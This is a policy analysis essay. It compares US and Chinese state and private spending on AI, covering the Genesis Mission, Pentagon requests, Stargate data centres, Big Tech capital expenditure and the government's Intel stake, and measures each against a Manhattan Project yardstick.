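Trump's decision on Nvidia's H200 chip is the strongest evidence against a state race to AGI. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell the chip to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds. The Chinese government apparently held up the deliveries, but the US government was willing to allow the sales, and even an older chip like the H200 provides compute, which Chinese laboratories lack most. A government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would be very unlikely to let its rival buy the means to build it in return for a share of the proceeds.

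The sales make more sense in a contest over markets. The commission's 2024 chapter describes a "flywheel" at Nvidia, in which companies that buy its chips train more developers to use its software, and those developers need more of its chips. When Chinese customers stay with Nvidia, Huawei doesn't get their business. Selling to them is a reasonable commercial strategy, but it also gives Chinese laboratories more computing power.

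In 2025, a year after calling for a race to AGI, the commission recommended that Chinese customers rent the most advanced permitted chips through the cloud instead of buying them. American providers would have to verify customers' identities and report suspicious use. This would be safer than selling the chips, because a provider can cut off a customer's access but a seller can't recall a chip. However, a Chinese laboratory could still train its models on American machines.

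### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the government to call AI "Super Intelligence". People who heard only that might well conclude that the government had started a programme to build a machine far more capable than any person.

The order renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The term covers AI of any kind, including spam filters, chatbots and software that reads X-rays, so an agency can have a "Super Intelligence" budget without doing any research on superintelligence. The new name doesn't set a technical goal, and a president can't create a large programme by renaming a field, because Congress controls the money. The six companies that signed a "Super Intelligence" accord at the White House that day made voluntary promises about safety controls and didn't promise to build anything.

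The name may still cause trouble, because Chinese analysts will have to work out whether an American "Super Intelligence" programme is about hospital software or military dominance, much as American analysts have to with the Chinese phrase for general AI. If they guess wrong, the name could have some of the provocative effect that Lovely feared from a real project. Better evidence of a superintelligence programme than its name would be a large appropriation for a single system, an official with authority over several laboratories, or a DX rating for their chips.

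The commission's proposal had three of the six features: state funding, a single product and priority access to scarce inputs. Congress never acted on it, so the American government's policy towards AGI has none of them.

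## The Genesis Mission and direct federal spending on AI

Congress never funded the Manhattan Project-style race to AGI that the commission had asked for. A year after that request, on 24 November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a different programme that aims to speed up science with AI, and called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He gave the work to the Department of Energy, which inherited the wartime project's laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge.

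### What the order requires

Trump's order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), requires the Department of Energy to build an "American Science and Security Platform". This will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud computing, federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, AI agents and robotic laboratories. In materials research, for example, a model could propose a new alloy, a simulation could screen it, and a robotic laboratory could make and test the best candidates. The results would go back into the model to improve its next proposals.

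| Days after the order | Date | What the department had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 scientific challenges |
| 90 | 22 February | Identify the computing available to the mission |
| 120 | 24 March | Choose the first datasets and models |
| 240 | 22 July | Review the laboratories' capacity for robotic experiments |
| 270 | 21 August | Demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |

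By the last deadline, Energy Secretary Chris Wright only had to "seek to demonstrate" the platform, and only if the money was available.

The 17 national laboratories supply supercomputers, data and scientific staff. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, works on classified AI (Jamison, *The Genesis Mission*, 2026). Companies provide general AI models and more computing power. By February 2026 the partners included Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery*, 2026).

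The order doesn't mention AGI. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, complained in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* that people focus too much on the AI, when "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". He aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

The department plans to train specialised models on scientific data and get general models from companies that are developing them anyway. A system that could carry out the whole cycle of research by itself would arguably be most of the way to AGI, but the department isn't trying to build the general part of such a system.

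### The first year

In June 2026, NNSA announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that it called the "first tangible demonstration of the platform". Its engineers designed the vehicle with two supercomputers and made it partly by 3D printing. In May, they had dropped it twice from 32,000 feet over a test range in Utah. NNSA (2026) claims that the vehicle was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster to develop than it would have been with traditional manufacturing. Some of that saving presumably came from the 3D printing rather than the AI.

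The department demonstrated the platform on 22 July, a month before the deadline. After several delays, the audience at a Washington hotel watched a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some viewers, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). Researchers can sign in once, choose an AI model and start work without waiting for procurement. They can also use simulation agents and the laboratories' data. This is useful, and getting so many institutions to accept a single sign-on took months, but it was a modest start for a platform that should eventually run experiments by itself.

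At the same event the department announced awards to 278 research teams, worth $250 million in total, or about $900,000 per team. In October it gave another $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. One will model the operation of a fusion device, and another is meant to cut the design time for specialised chips from months to minutes. These look like ordinary research grants, spread across many teams and purposes.

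### Who is paying

More than 15 agencies have promised the mission over $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon expected to contribute more than $200 million in 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027. The National Science Foundation (NSF) promised more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for datasets, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

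This total has some of the same weaknesses as the Chinese fund announcements. The White House didn't say over what period the agencies would spend the money, and part of it depends on budgets that Congress hasn't passed. Agencies may also have included research they would have funded anyway.

The Department of Energy (2026) announced that companies and other partners had promised more than $800 million by July. By November, they had promised $2.5 billion. Much of this is computing credits and access to models, which probably cost the companies less than their stated value.

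For 2027 the administration requested $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's new AI and quantum office, largely to support three supercomputers called Lux, Equinox and Solstice. It planned to take the money from funds that Congress had approved for hydrogen energy (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Both chambers rejected the request, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

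In November Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work at the Energy Department. House appropriators support the mission but have asked for more detail on its costs, according to a June summary by the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026). In late November Congress hadn't passed a 2027 budget, and the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap that runs to 11 December.

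Gil told FedScoop that funding was limiting the mission and that he had spent many months giving members of Congress briefings and demonstrations. The Manhattan Project needed only a few congressional leaders to get its money approved, and most members didn't know what the money was for.

### Does the mission deserve the comparison?

The administration has a reasonable historical argument for the label. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said in July that America's greatest scientific achievements came from "national mobilizations paired with the construction of new institutions". The Manhattan Project left behind a system of national laboratories, and the Genesis Mission is meant to get those laboratories, universities and industry working together again.

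*Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that some officials go further and compare the mission's scale with that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The spending doesn't support that comparison. Even the claim of wartime urgency is hard to reconcile with Gil's description of the mission as "a decade-long endeavor".

Li Yan, a Chinese analyst, rejected the comparison with the Manhattan Project within weeks of the Genesis Mission's launch. Li directs an institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) calls the label "little more than a political rallying point". Li argues that the Manhattan Project could concentrate on one engineering problem in secret, while AI develops through constant changes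 in data, methods and computing, across many countries and often in the open.

Li is right about the difference in purpose but overstates the central control. Trump's order offers researchers shared tools and leaves companies free to develop AI elsewhere. It doesn't try to steer all AI discovery through one national platform, which is what Li warns against. The order also doesn't mention China, although Li says it acknowledges that American science lags behind China's.

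The six features give a more exact test. The government pays for much of the mission, but not on a wartime scale. Even if the agencies spent their whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4 percent of the $127 billion American yardstick. The Senate's proposal for the Energy Department is 0.4 percent of it.

The Genesis Mission also has no single product. Its list of challenges has grown from 26 to 33 and now ranges from childhood cancer to tracing the origin of nuclear material. In November, Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to judge the mission by any one breakthrough, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

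Several people share command of the Genesis Mission. Kratsios provides general leadership, Wright is responsible for the Energy Department's work, and Gil directs the mission. Other agencies take part according to their own mandates and budgets, so Gil has to persuade them to cooperate, whereas Groves could have given them orders.

The ownership terms are almost the reverse of DuPont's. Research teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets the right to use them. The government does own its laboratories' supercomputers and the results of its weapons work. Most of the mission is public, though some of its research is classified. The order does not give the mission priority over other chip buyers.

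### The Pentagon's much larger request

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier laboratories, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, for up to $200 million each. The combined maximum of $800 million is about 0.1 percent of what the leading American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. The Pentagon became a customer, and the laboratories kept ownership of their models. The Pentagon and Anthropic later disagreed over the terms of their contract.

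The Pentagon's plans for 2027 look much more like a Manhattan Project. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of supercomputers and highly secure data centres that the government would own. MeriTalk reports a larger request of $46 billion for "sovereign" AI infrastructure, which the administration says would replace scattered systems with "a unified, government-owned AI architecture". The larger request probably includes the AI Arsenal, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

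With that much computing power, the government could later train its own frontier model. The Pentagon wants its own computers, but for now it relies on companies for the AI models it is fitting into battle management, threat detection and logistics.

It may not get the machines either. The administration put the $46 billion in a budget reconciliation package, which the Senate can pass with a simple majority. In November Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the package into the ordinary defence bill. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* names missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions as priorities, but not AI infrastructure.

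Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to keep pushing for the package whatever happened in the midterm elections. Democrats then won both chambers, according to Defense Daily's *House Appropriators Pass Energy And Water Bill With Less NNSA Funds*. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel, has said Congress is "out of time" for reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. Congress therefore looks unlikely to approve the AI money in the form the Pentagon wanted.

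### Civilian research and public computing

Congress protected most civilian research from the cuts Trump requested for 2026. He had proposed cutting NSF's budget by 57 percent, but Congress gave it $8.8 billion, according to FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies*. The Energy Department's Office of Science got $8.25 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Only part of each budget goes to AI. The Office of Science's computing programme, which runs supercomputers and funds research in mathematics and computer science, got $1.12 billion.

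The administration proposed cutting the Office of Science's budget by 13 percent for 2027. Including the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office, the department's science budget would have stayed roughly level, but with more money for supercomputers and less for research. The administration wanted AI to accelerate science, but its request included the kind of cuts to federal research that Li had named as a threat to the mission.

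The Energy Department's El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora took the top three places in the November 2025 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department is also building the American Science Cloud to connect its laboratories' computing, data and AI models, and had announced $40 million for it by April 2026. Since 2024 NSF has piloted the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time from agencies and companies. These programmes help researchers who can't afford to rent thousands of chips, but they are far too small to compete with the companies' data centres.

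### The total against the yardstick

Isolating AI's share of the research budgets is difficult, so it is safer to start with a deliberately generous count:

- NSF and the Office of Science in full: $8.8 billion + $8.25 billion ≈ $17 billion, about 13 percent of the yardstick.
- Genesis commitments, if agencies spent them all in one year: $5 billion, about 4 percent.
- The four laboratory contracts at their ceilings: $0.8 billion, about 0.6 percent.
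- Total: about $23 billion, or 18 percent.

This total counts every particle accelerator and Antarctic research station as AI, and some of the Genesis money twice, but it leaves out AI work inside weapons programmes and medical research, which could add several billion dollars. Adding the Pentagon's $46 billion request would bring the total to about $69 billion, or 54 percent. Federal spending at that level would be a serious national effort, but Congress hasn't approved it.

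The reconciliation request includes $102.5 billion for "next-generation technologies and autonomous systems", which is 81 percent of the yardstick. Counting all of it as AI spending would be a mistake, because more than half is for building drones. American commentators have made the same kind of mistake with Chinese announcements.

### What has a Chinese counterpart

The Genesis platform closely resembles the AI system for scientists that China put on its National Supercomputing Network in December 2025. Both governments also give AI grants to researchers in many fields and subsidise computing for people who couldn't otherwise afford it. China's computing programme is broader because its network and vouchers also serve ordinary businesses.

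The Pentagon's infrastructure request partly resembles Beijing's draft plan for state data centres, which would cost about $59 billion a year. As of the latest reports, neither government had adopted its plan. The Chinese centres would sell computing to outside customers, while the Pentagon wants machines for its own use.

There are no publicly known Chinese contracts with frontier laboratories on the scale of the Pentagon's. China's military surely buys AI too, but it publishes so little that Acharya and Arnold had to guess at its research spending. These American budgets contain nothing like China's guidance funds, which buy shares in thousands of start-ups.

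The Genesis Mission has one of the six features, state funding, and only a loose form of a second, single command. The Pentagon's proposed computers would add state ownership and bring spending to a much larger share of GDP, but Congress hasn't funded them.

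## Stargate and the private money behind American AI

Federal programmes pay for only a small part of American AI, and companies and their investors pay for nearly all the rest. People often mistake the companies' best-known project, Stargate, for a government programme because President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. The heads of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank appeared with him and promised to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years.

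- Stargate as announced: $500 billion ÷ 4 = $125 billion a year, about 98 percent of the American yardstick.

Stargate's announced spending was almost exactly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's, but the announcement included no money from the US government.

### From joint venture to a set of leases

OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes a new company that would build data centres for OpenAI and start by deploying $100 billion "immediately". The first shareholders were to be SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company MGX. Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund helped to found MGX, so Abu Dhabi's government had closer ties to the original funders than any other government did. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

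A year later, the joint venture had no staff and wasn't developing any data centres, according to three people cited in The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. The partners had argued over who was responsible for what. OpenAI then tried to build its own data centres, but lenders wouldn't finance billion-dollar projects by a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI went back to Oracle and SoftBank, made a separate deal with each, and bought computing from Amazon, Google and others. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment on this account, but it fits the contracts they have announced since.

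Stargate is now mostly a name for data centres that OpenAI rents. A deal with Oracle from July 2025 covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American sites. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. The main sites have different owners:

| Site | Who owns and runs it | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, a developer, owns the site and Oracle runs the servers | Nearly complete in November 2026 |
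| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy, a SoftBank company, develops and owns it | Work began in October 2025 |
| New Mexico | Oracle owns the chips | Under construction |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy will build, own and run it | First 800 megawatts due in 2028 |

Two of Abilene's eight buildings were running in March 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). Oracle said that by November OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there, and that Oracle was about to receive Nvidia's next generation of machines at another Texas campus, in Shackelford County, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. The New Mexico site may become much larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have computing power equal to 5.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of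 2028.

Unlike the Manhattan Project's contractors, who answered to General Groves, the companies behind Stargate don't take orders from a common authority. They spent months discussing an expansion of Abilene from 1.2 to about 2 gigawatts, but the talks failed over financing and OpenAI's changing forecasts of what it needed. The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre* reports that Nvidia then paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit and helped court Meta, an OpenAI competitor, as a tenant, to keep chips from its rival AMD out of the new buildings.

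### Who bears the loss in Ohio

The Ohio campus is the largest of these projects, although OpenAI didn't use the Stargate name when announcing it. OpenAI (2026) has agreed to rent about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. It will start paying for each part only when that part is finished, using its revenue and money from investors. SB Energy therefore has to borrow and build years before most of the rent arrives, and its lenders need some assurance that OpenAI will still be able to pay.

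Nvidia provides much of that assurance. It is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts. If OpenAI gives up the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss, Nvidia will reportedly cover the difference, up to $105 billion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Nvidia would owe money only after specified events, such as OpenAI's insolvency (Data Center Frontier, *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*), so this guarantee isn't spending.

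Nvidia accepts much of the risk in Ohio because it wants the order, much as the government bore the loss in DuPont's wartime contract because it wanted plutonium. The campus will use only Nvidia's chips, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars' worth. The arrangement is weak because OpenAI would be most likely to default in a general collapse of AI spending, when Nvidia would also be losing sales. The US government has no announced obligation to step in, though it might face pressure to.

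### What the government contributes

Washington helps Stargate and similar projects in several ways, most visibly in Ohio:

- Land. The Department of Energy is leasing part of the former Portsmouth uranium plant to a company affiliated with SB Energy, which will also pay for a faster cleanup. Baxtel, a data-centre trade site, reports that Portsmouth is one of 16 federal sites chosen for rapid data-centre construction.
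- Power and diplomacy. Japan is providing $33.3 billion for 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation at the site. Reuters (2026) reports that this comes from the $550 billion that Japan promised to invest under a trade deal with the United States.
- Permits. The administration wants faster approvals for data centres, but the Ohio project still depends on permits and environmental reviews.
- Tariff relief. In April 2025 Trump exempted computers and chips from his new "reciprocal" tariffs, which saved data-centre builders a large cost.

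The Japanese money is the nearest thing here to state finance, because the US government obtained it and influenced where it went. If we count all of it as American public money and spread it over the six years of construction:

- Ohio power plant: $33.3 billion ÷ 6 ≈ $5.6 billion a year, about 4 percent of the yardstick.

Baxtel also reports that the US government would own the gas plant, whereas Deutscher describes it as SB Energy's project. If Baxtel is right, Washington would have some influence over the private AI campus as its landlord and main power supplier, but it still wouldn't own the chips or the models.

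Portsmouth enriched uranium for American weapons during the Cold War, as Oak Ridge had during the Manhattan Project. But at Oak Ridge the government bought the plant and kept the uranium, while in Ohio it is renting out the land, and SB Energy is paying for the new power lines.

### How much the largest companies spend

Stargate is only part of a much larger building programme. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026 after their first-quarter results. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks how their plans have changed, in billions of dollars:

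| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

*AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) reports that this is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter. At that rate, they spend the annual amount of the American yardstick in about eight weeks.

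The total leaves out several other big spenders, including SpaceX and Oracle. SpaceX, which runs the Colossus data centres in Tennessee, plans to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report. Oracle pays for many of OpenAI's machines.

Until recently the companies could pay for all this from their earnings. But in the first nine months of 2026, the four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects, while their businesses generated $542.9 billion in cash. It was the first time since 2011 that their spending had exceeded their cash flow, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. They have cut share buybacks by 83 percent and are raising outside money. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of securities, and Meta plans to sell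 $95 billion with support from chipmakers.

Private companies can therefore pay for something the size of the Manhattan Project, but unlike its leaders, they need investors' continued support. After the third-quarter results, the four companies lost almost $900 billion in market value. In a November survey of fund managers cited in PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*, 52 percent expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16 percent wanted companies to increase capital spending.

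### What Chinese companies spend

Chinese companies spend far less. Alibaba has pledged more than $53 billion over three years, according to Chan's (2026) testimony to Congress in April. That is about $18 billion a year, while Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026 alone. In mid-2025, RAND put private Chinese investment in AI, including ByteDance's, in the tens of billions of dollars. Even if Tencent and ByteDance, which are also major investors, each spent twice as much as Alibaba, the three would invest about $88 billion a year, an eighth of what the four American companies plan.

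There is no single reliable total for Chinese companies, but the estimates and plans for China's AI spending allow three rough calculations against its GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan:

- Bank of America's 2025 forecast, minus its figure for the government: 600 to 700 billion − 400 billion = 200 to 300 billion yuan, or 0.14 to 0.21 percent of GDP.
- The Renmin University forecast for big technology companies and telecoms operators in 2025: 490 billion yuan, or 0.35 percent.
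- The official forecast for computing networks from 2026 to 2030, minus the draft state plan: (4 trillion − 2 trillion) ÷ 5 = 400 billion yuan a year, or 0.29 percent.

The third calculation depends on the unconfirmed assumption that private companies account for the whole gap between the two plans. The second includes state-owned telecoms operators, so it probably overstates private spending. Still, all three put Chinese company spending below 0.4 percent of GDP.

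There is a similar gap in outside investment in AI companies. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted $109.1 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024 and $9.3 billion in China. These figures leave out most of what Amazon and Alibaba spend on their own data centres. They are also out of date. In 2026 DeepSeek alone raised more than twice the Chinese total for 2024, with state investors providing about a fifth of the money.

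### Public and private shares compared

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Company capital expenditure | $720–740 billion, 2.3% of GDP | 200–490 billion yuan, 0.14–0.35% |
| Public spending | $23 billion, 0.07% | Up to 400 billion yuan, 0.29% |
| Yardstick (government money only) | $127 billion, 0.4% | 561 billion yuan, 0.4% |
| Public part of the combined spending | 3% | 45–67% |

The American public figure is the generous count that includes the whole budgets of two research agencies. The Chinese public figure is the top of Bank of America's forecast range, so the Chinese government's true share may be lower. The company figures come from different years, 2026 for the United States and mainly 2025 for China. Some Chinese money may be counted in both rows, through state-owned companies such as China Mobile.

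None of these problems is big enough to reverse the comparison. Relative to the size of its economy, China's government probably spends several times as much on AI as America's does. But American companies spend so much that overall the United States invests at least three and a half times as large a share of its GDP as China does. About half of China's spending comes from its government, so a comparison of companies alone would miss it.

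Capital expenditure is also a poor measure of work on AGI. Amazon's includes warehouses, and all four companies build data centres for ordinary cloud customers, advertising and other services. Some of the money goes to sites abroad. The companies don't say how much goes towards AGI, but the share wouldn't have to be large to match the Manhattan Project:

- $127 billion ÷ $730 billion ≈ 17 percent.

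If about a sixth of the four companies' spending went to AGI research, they would be putting as large a share of American GDP into AGI as the Manhattan Project used, and the government would not be paying for it.

### What the American companies say they are building

OpenAI called Stargate a "critical" step towards AGI. Son went further at the White House, saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but wasn't the goal, because superintelligence would follow and solve problems people never thought they could solve, according to Fortune (2025). Chinese officials have said nothing comparable about the national computing network.

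The other leading American companies have similar aims but describe them differently. Google's laboratory, DeepMind, has worked towards AGI since before Google bought it in 2014. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2025 that he wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence". Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI", which he has compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

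Like the Chinese founders' statements, these also help attract investors and staff, so actions are better evidence. OpenAI has trained its most advanced public model at Abilene, and it says it needs the Ohio campus both to train new models and to meet demand for its products. Sales to ordinary customers help pay for research on AGI, and investors cover the losses partly because they hope for AGI. Brookings warns that this could pull the rest of the American economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI".

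### China as an argument

OpenAI presented Stargate as a way to "secure American leadership in AI" and protect national security. It didn't name China, but American companies often do when they want something from Washington. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* reproduces part of a March 2025 letter from OpenAI to the White House science office. In it, OpenAI argued that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works and American ones couldn't.

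Other companies have drawn different conclusions from the same rivalry. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports because chips would help China catch up. Nvidia wants looser controls because, it argues, tight ones leave the Chinese market to Huawei. Meta has argued that Washington should support freely available American models so that the world doesn't depend on Chinese ones. Each company's conclusion suits its business, or at least doesn't hurt it much.

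Some of these arguments may be right, since Chinese laboratories are serious competitors. But all of them would be just as strong if China were only trying to sell cheaper models and chips, so officials in Washington shouldn't treat them as evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI.

### The calls to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei and other laboratory heads called for slower development of the most advanced models. This weakened the argument that America must not slow down, because people leading the competing laboratories no longer accepted it. But Amodei still accepted part of the argument about competition with China, and wanted American chip controls to stay. Both Beijing and Trump refused to slow down.

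The companies' spending plans barely changed. At the end of October, the top of the four companies' combined range for 2026 was only $5 billion lower than in July. Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion, which Fitzgerald attributes to late deliveries by outside suppliers of data-centre capacity. Meta raised the bottom of its range. In November Oracle announced that it was raising $20 billion, half in shares and half in debt, and said its contract with OpenAI was now fully funded. SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its data centres in 2027, about three times its 2026 investment.

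Spending is a slow and imprecise test of restraint. The companies had committed to many of these projects before September, and a laboratory that delays a training run can use the same chips to serve customers. The calls may therefore have changed how laboratories use their chips but not how many they buy.

A government running a single project could order it to slow down. Amodei can slow Anthropic, but he can't decide what Meta or Google builds, and a company that slows alone may lose customers and researchers to the others. Investors have more power over the pace because most of the companies now need their money, but investors are worried about returns, not safety. If they lose confidence, the race could slow for reasons unrelated to the dangers Amodei described.

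Stargate has none of the six features in full. As a share of GDP, its announced budget matches the Manhattan Project's, and its founders have a loose common aim of building AGI, but private companies pay for the data centres, own them and compete for the chips.

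## Intel, OpenAI and the US government as shareholder

American companies pay for nearly all of the country's AI and own what they build, but the US government has begun to take stakes in technology companies. In August 2025 it took 9.9 percent of the struggling chipmaker Intel. It has since made deals with dozens of other companies, and President Trump has talked about taking shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia. By early December 2026 the government had not announced a stake in any frontier laboratory.

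### How Intel's grants became shares

The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52 billion to bring chip factories to the United States. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion of this, but that Intel could collect the money only as it finished buildings or reached production targets. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion.

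The Commerce Department then exchanged the unpaid money for stock. Intel announced these terms on 22 August:

- Money: $5.7 billion in factory grants + $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US government = $8.9 billion.
- Shares: 433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion, or 9.9 percent of Intel.
- Warrant: for five years the government can buy another 5 percent at $20 a share, but only if Intel's ownership of its chip manufacturing business falls below 51 percent.

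The government has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote with Intel's board on most matters, except where a vote could endanger the funding agreement or Intel's relationship with Washington.

To release the $5.7 billion at once, Intel and the government dropped the construction and production targets. They also cancelled the government's right to reclaim the earlier $2.2 billion or share in the profits from it. The government therefore became a part-owner of Intel by giving up conditions on what Intel builds. The warrant only partly replaces those conditions, by making it costly for Intel to sell its factories. DuPont's wartime contract, by contrast, gave the government both ownership and control.

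The US government's 433.3 million Intel shares were worth $27.1 billion at the closing price on 1 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times opinion column *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026). They had been worth more than $61 billion in June. On 30 October, Intel's shares fell almost 29 percent after a weak forecast, which cut the value of the stake by about $12 billion (The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026)).

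These valuations include shares that the government doesn't have yet. Kasanmascheff reports that Intel issued about 275 million shares when the deal closed and set aside the other 159 million, which it releases as it earns the Secure Enclave payments. It released about 24 million in the first nine months of 2026:

- Shares received: (275 million + 24 million) × $62.54 ≈ $19 billion.

### Pressure and a lawsuit

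On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his business ties to China. They met four days later, and Trump began to praise him. When Trump announced the deal, he said Tan had "walked in wanting to keep his job", according to GBH (2025).

Court papers suggest that Intel's board had little choice. On 18 August David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, called Intel's finance chief. According to board minutes quoted by the Los Angeles Times, Shapiro advised against making "the mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said he couldn't predict the consequences of a refusal.

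The papers come from a suit that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, brought on the company's behalf in March 2026. He argues that the directors gave away a valuable stake for money Intel had already been promised, and that the Commerce Department had no authority to ask for shares. He wants the court to undo the deal. The department relies on wording in the CHIPS Act that lets it "enter into" such transactions "as may be necessary", and says the law gives the secretary discretion over the terms of funding. Intel's lawyers say the directors negotiated better terms and got the money sooner. The defendants asked the court in May to dismiss the case, and there is no reported ruling.

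Paisner's first argument is slightly overstated, since Intel had not yet met all the conditions for the money. Cash in August 2025 was worth more to a company with falling revenue than a promise of cash after it finished its factories. The question of authority matters beyond Intel, because if a court accepts the department's reading, later administrations could ask for shares under other laws that let them set the terms of a grant.

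### A share of chip sales to China

The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences (Duffy and Mattingly (2025), in *The White House reportedly discussing taking a stake in Intel*). Trump later announced that the government's share for Nvidia's H200 would be 25 percent. The current rate is unclear. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) describes a January 2026 licensing rule requiring a share of the proceeds, but puts that share at an estimated 15 to 20 percent.

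The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and an earlier Los Angeles Times column called the arrangement unconstitutional. The government could answer that the companies agreed to pay, although they couldn't get the licences otherwise. The payments give the government a financial reason to approve sales that its export controls are supposed to limit, but they don't make it an owner of either company.

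### The talks about OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a government stake to Trump in 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns to American households. According to reports in June, OpenAI might donate shares to start such a fund. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Trump confirmed he was interested and spoke of "pieces" of the companies going to the public.

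People in the industry talked of giving up 1 to 5 percent (Axios' *Trump* (2026)). In July the Financial Times reported that Altman wanted all the leading AI companies to contribute 5 percent (Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants far more. He proposed a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares, with votes and board seats for the government and direct payments to citizens. At the valuation of $850 billion that OpenAI had in June:

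- Altman's proposal: 5 percent × $850 billion ≈ $42.5 billion, about $125 for each person in the country.
- Sanders' proposal: 50 percent × $850 billion = $425 billion.

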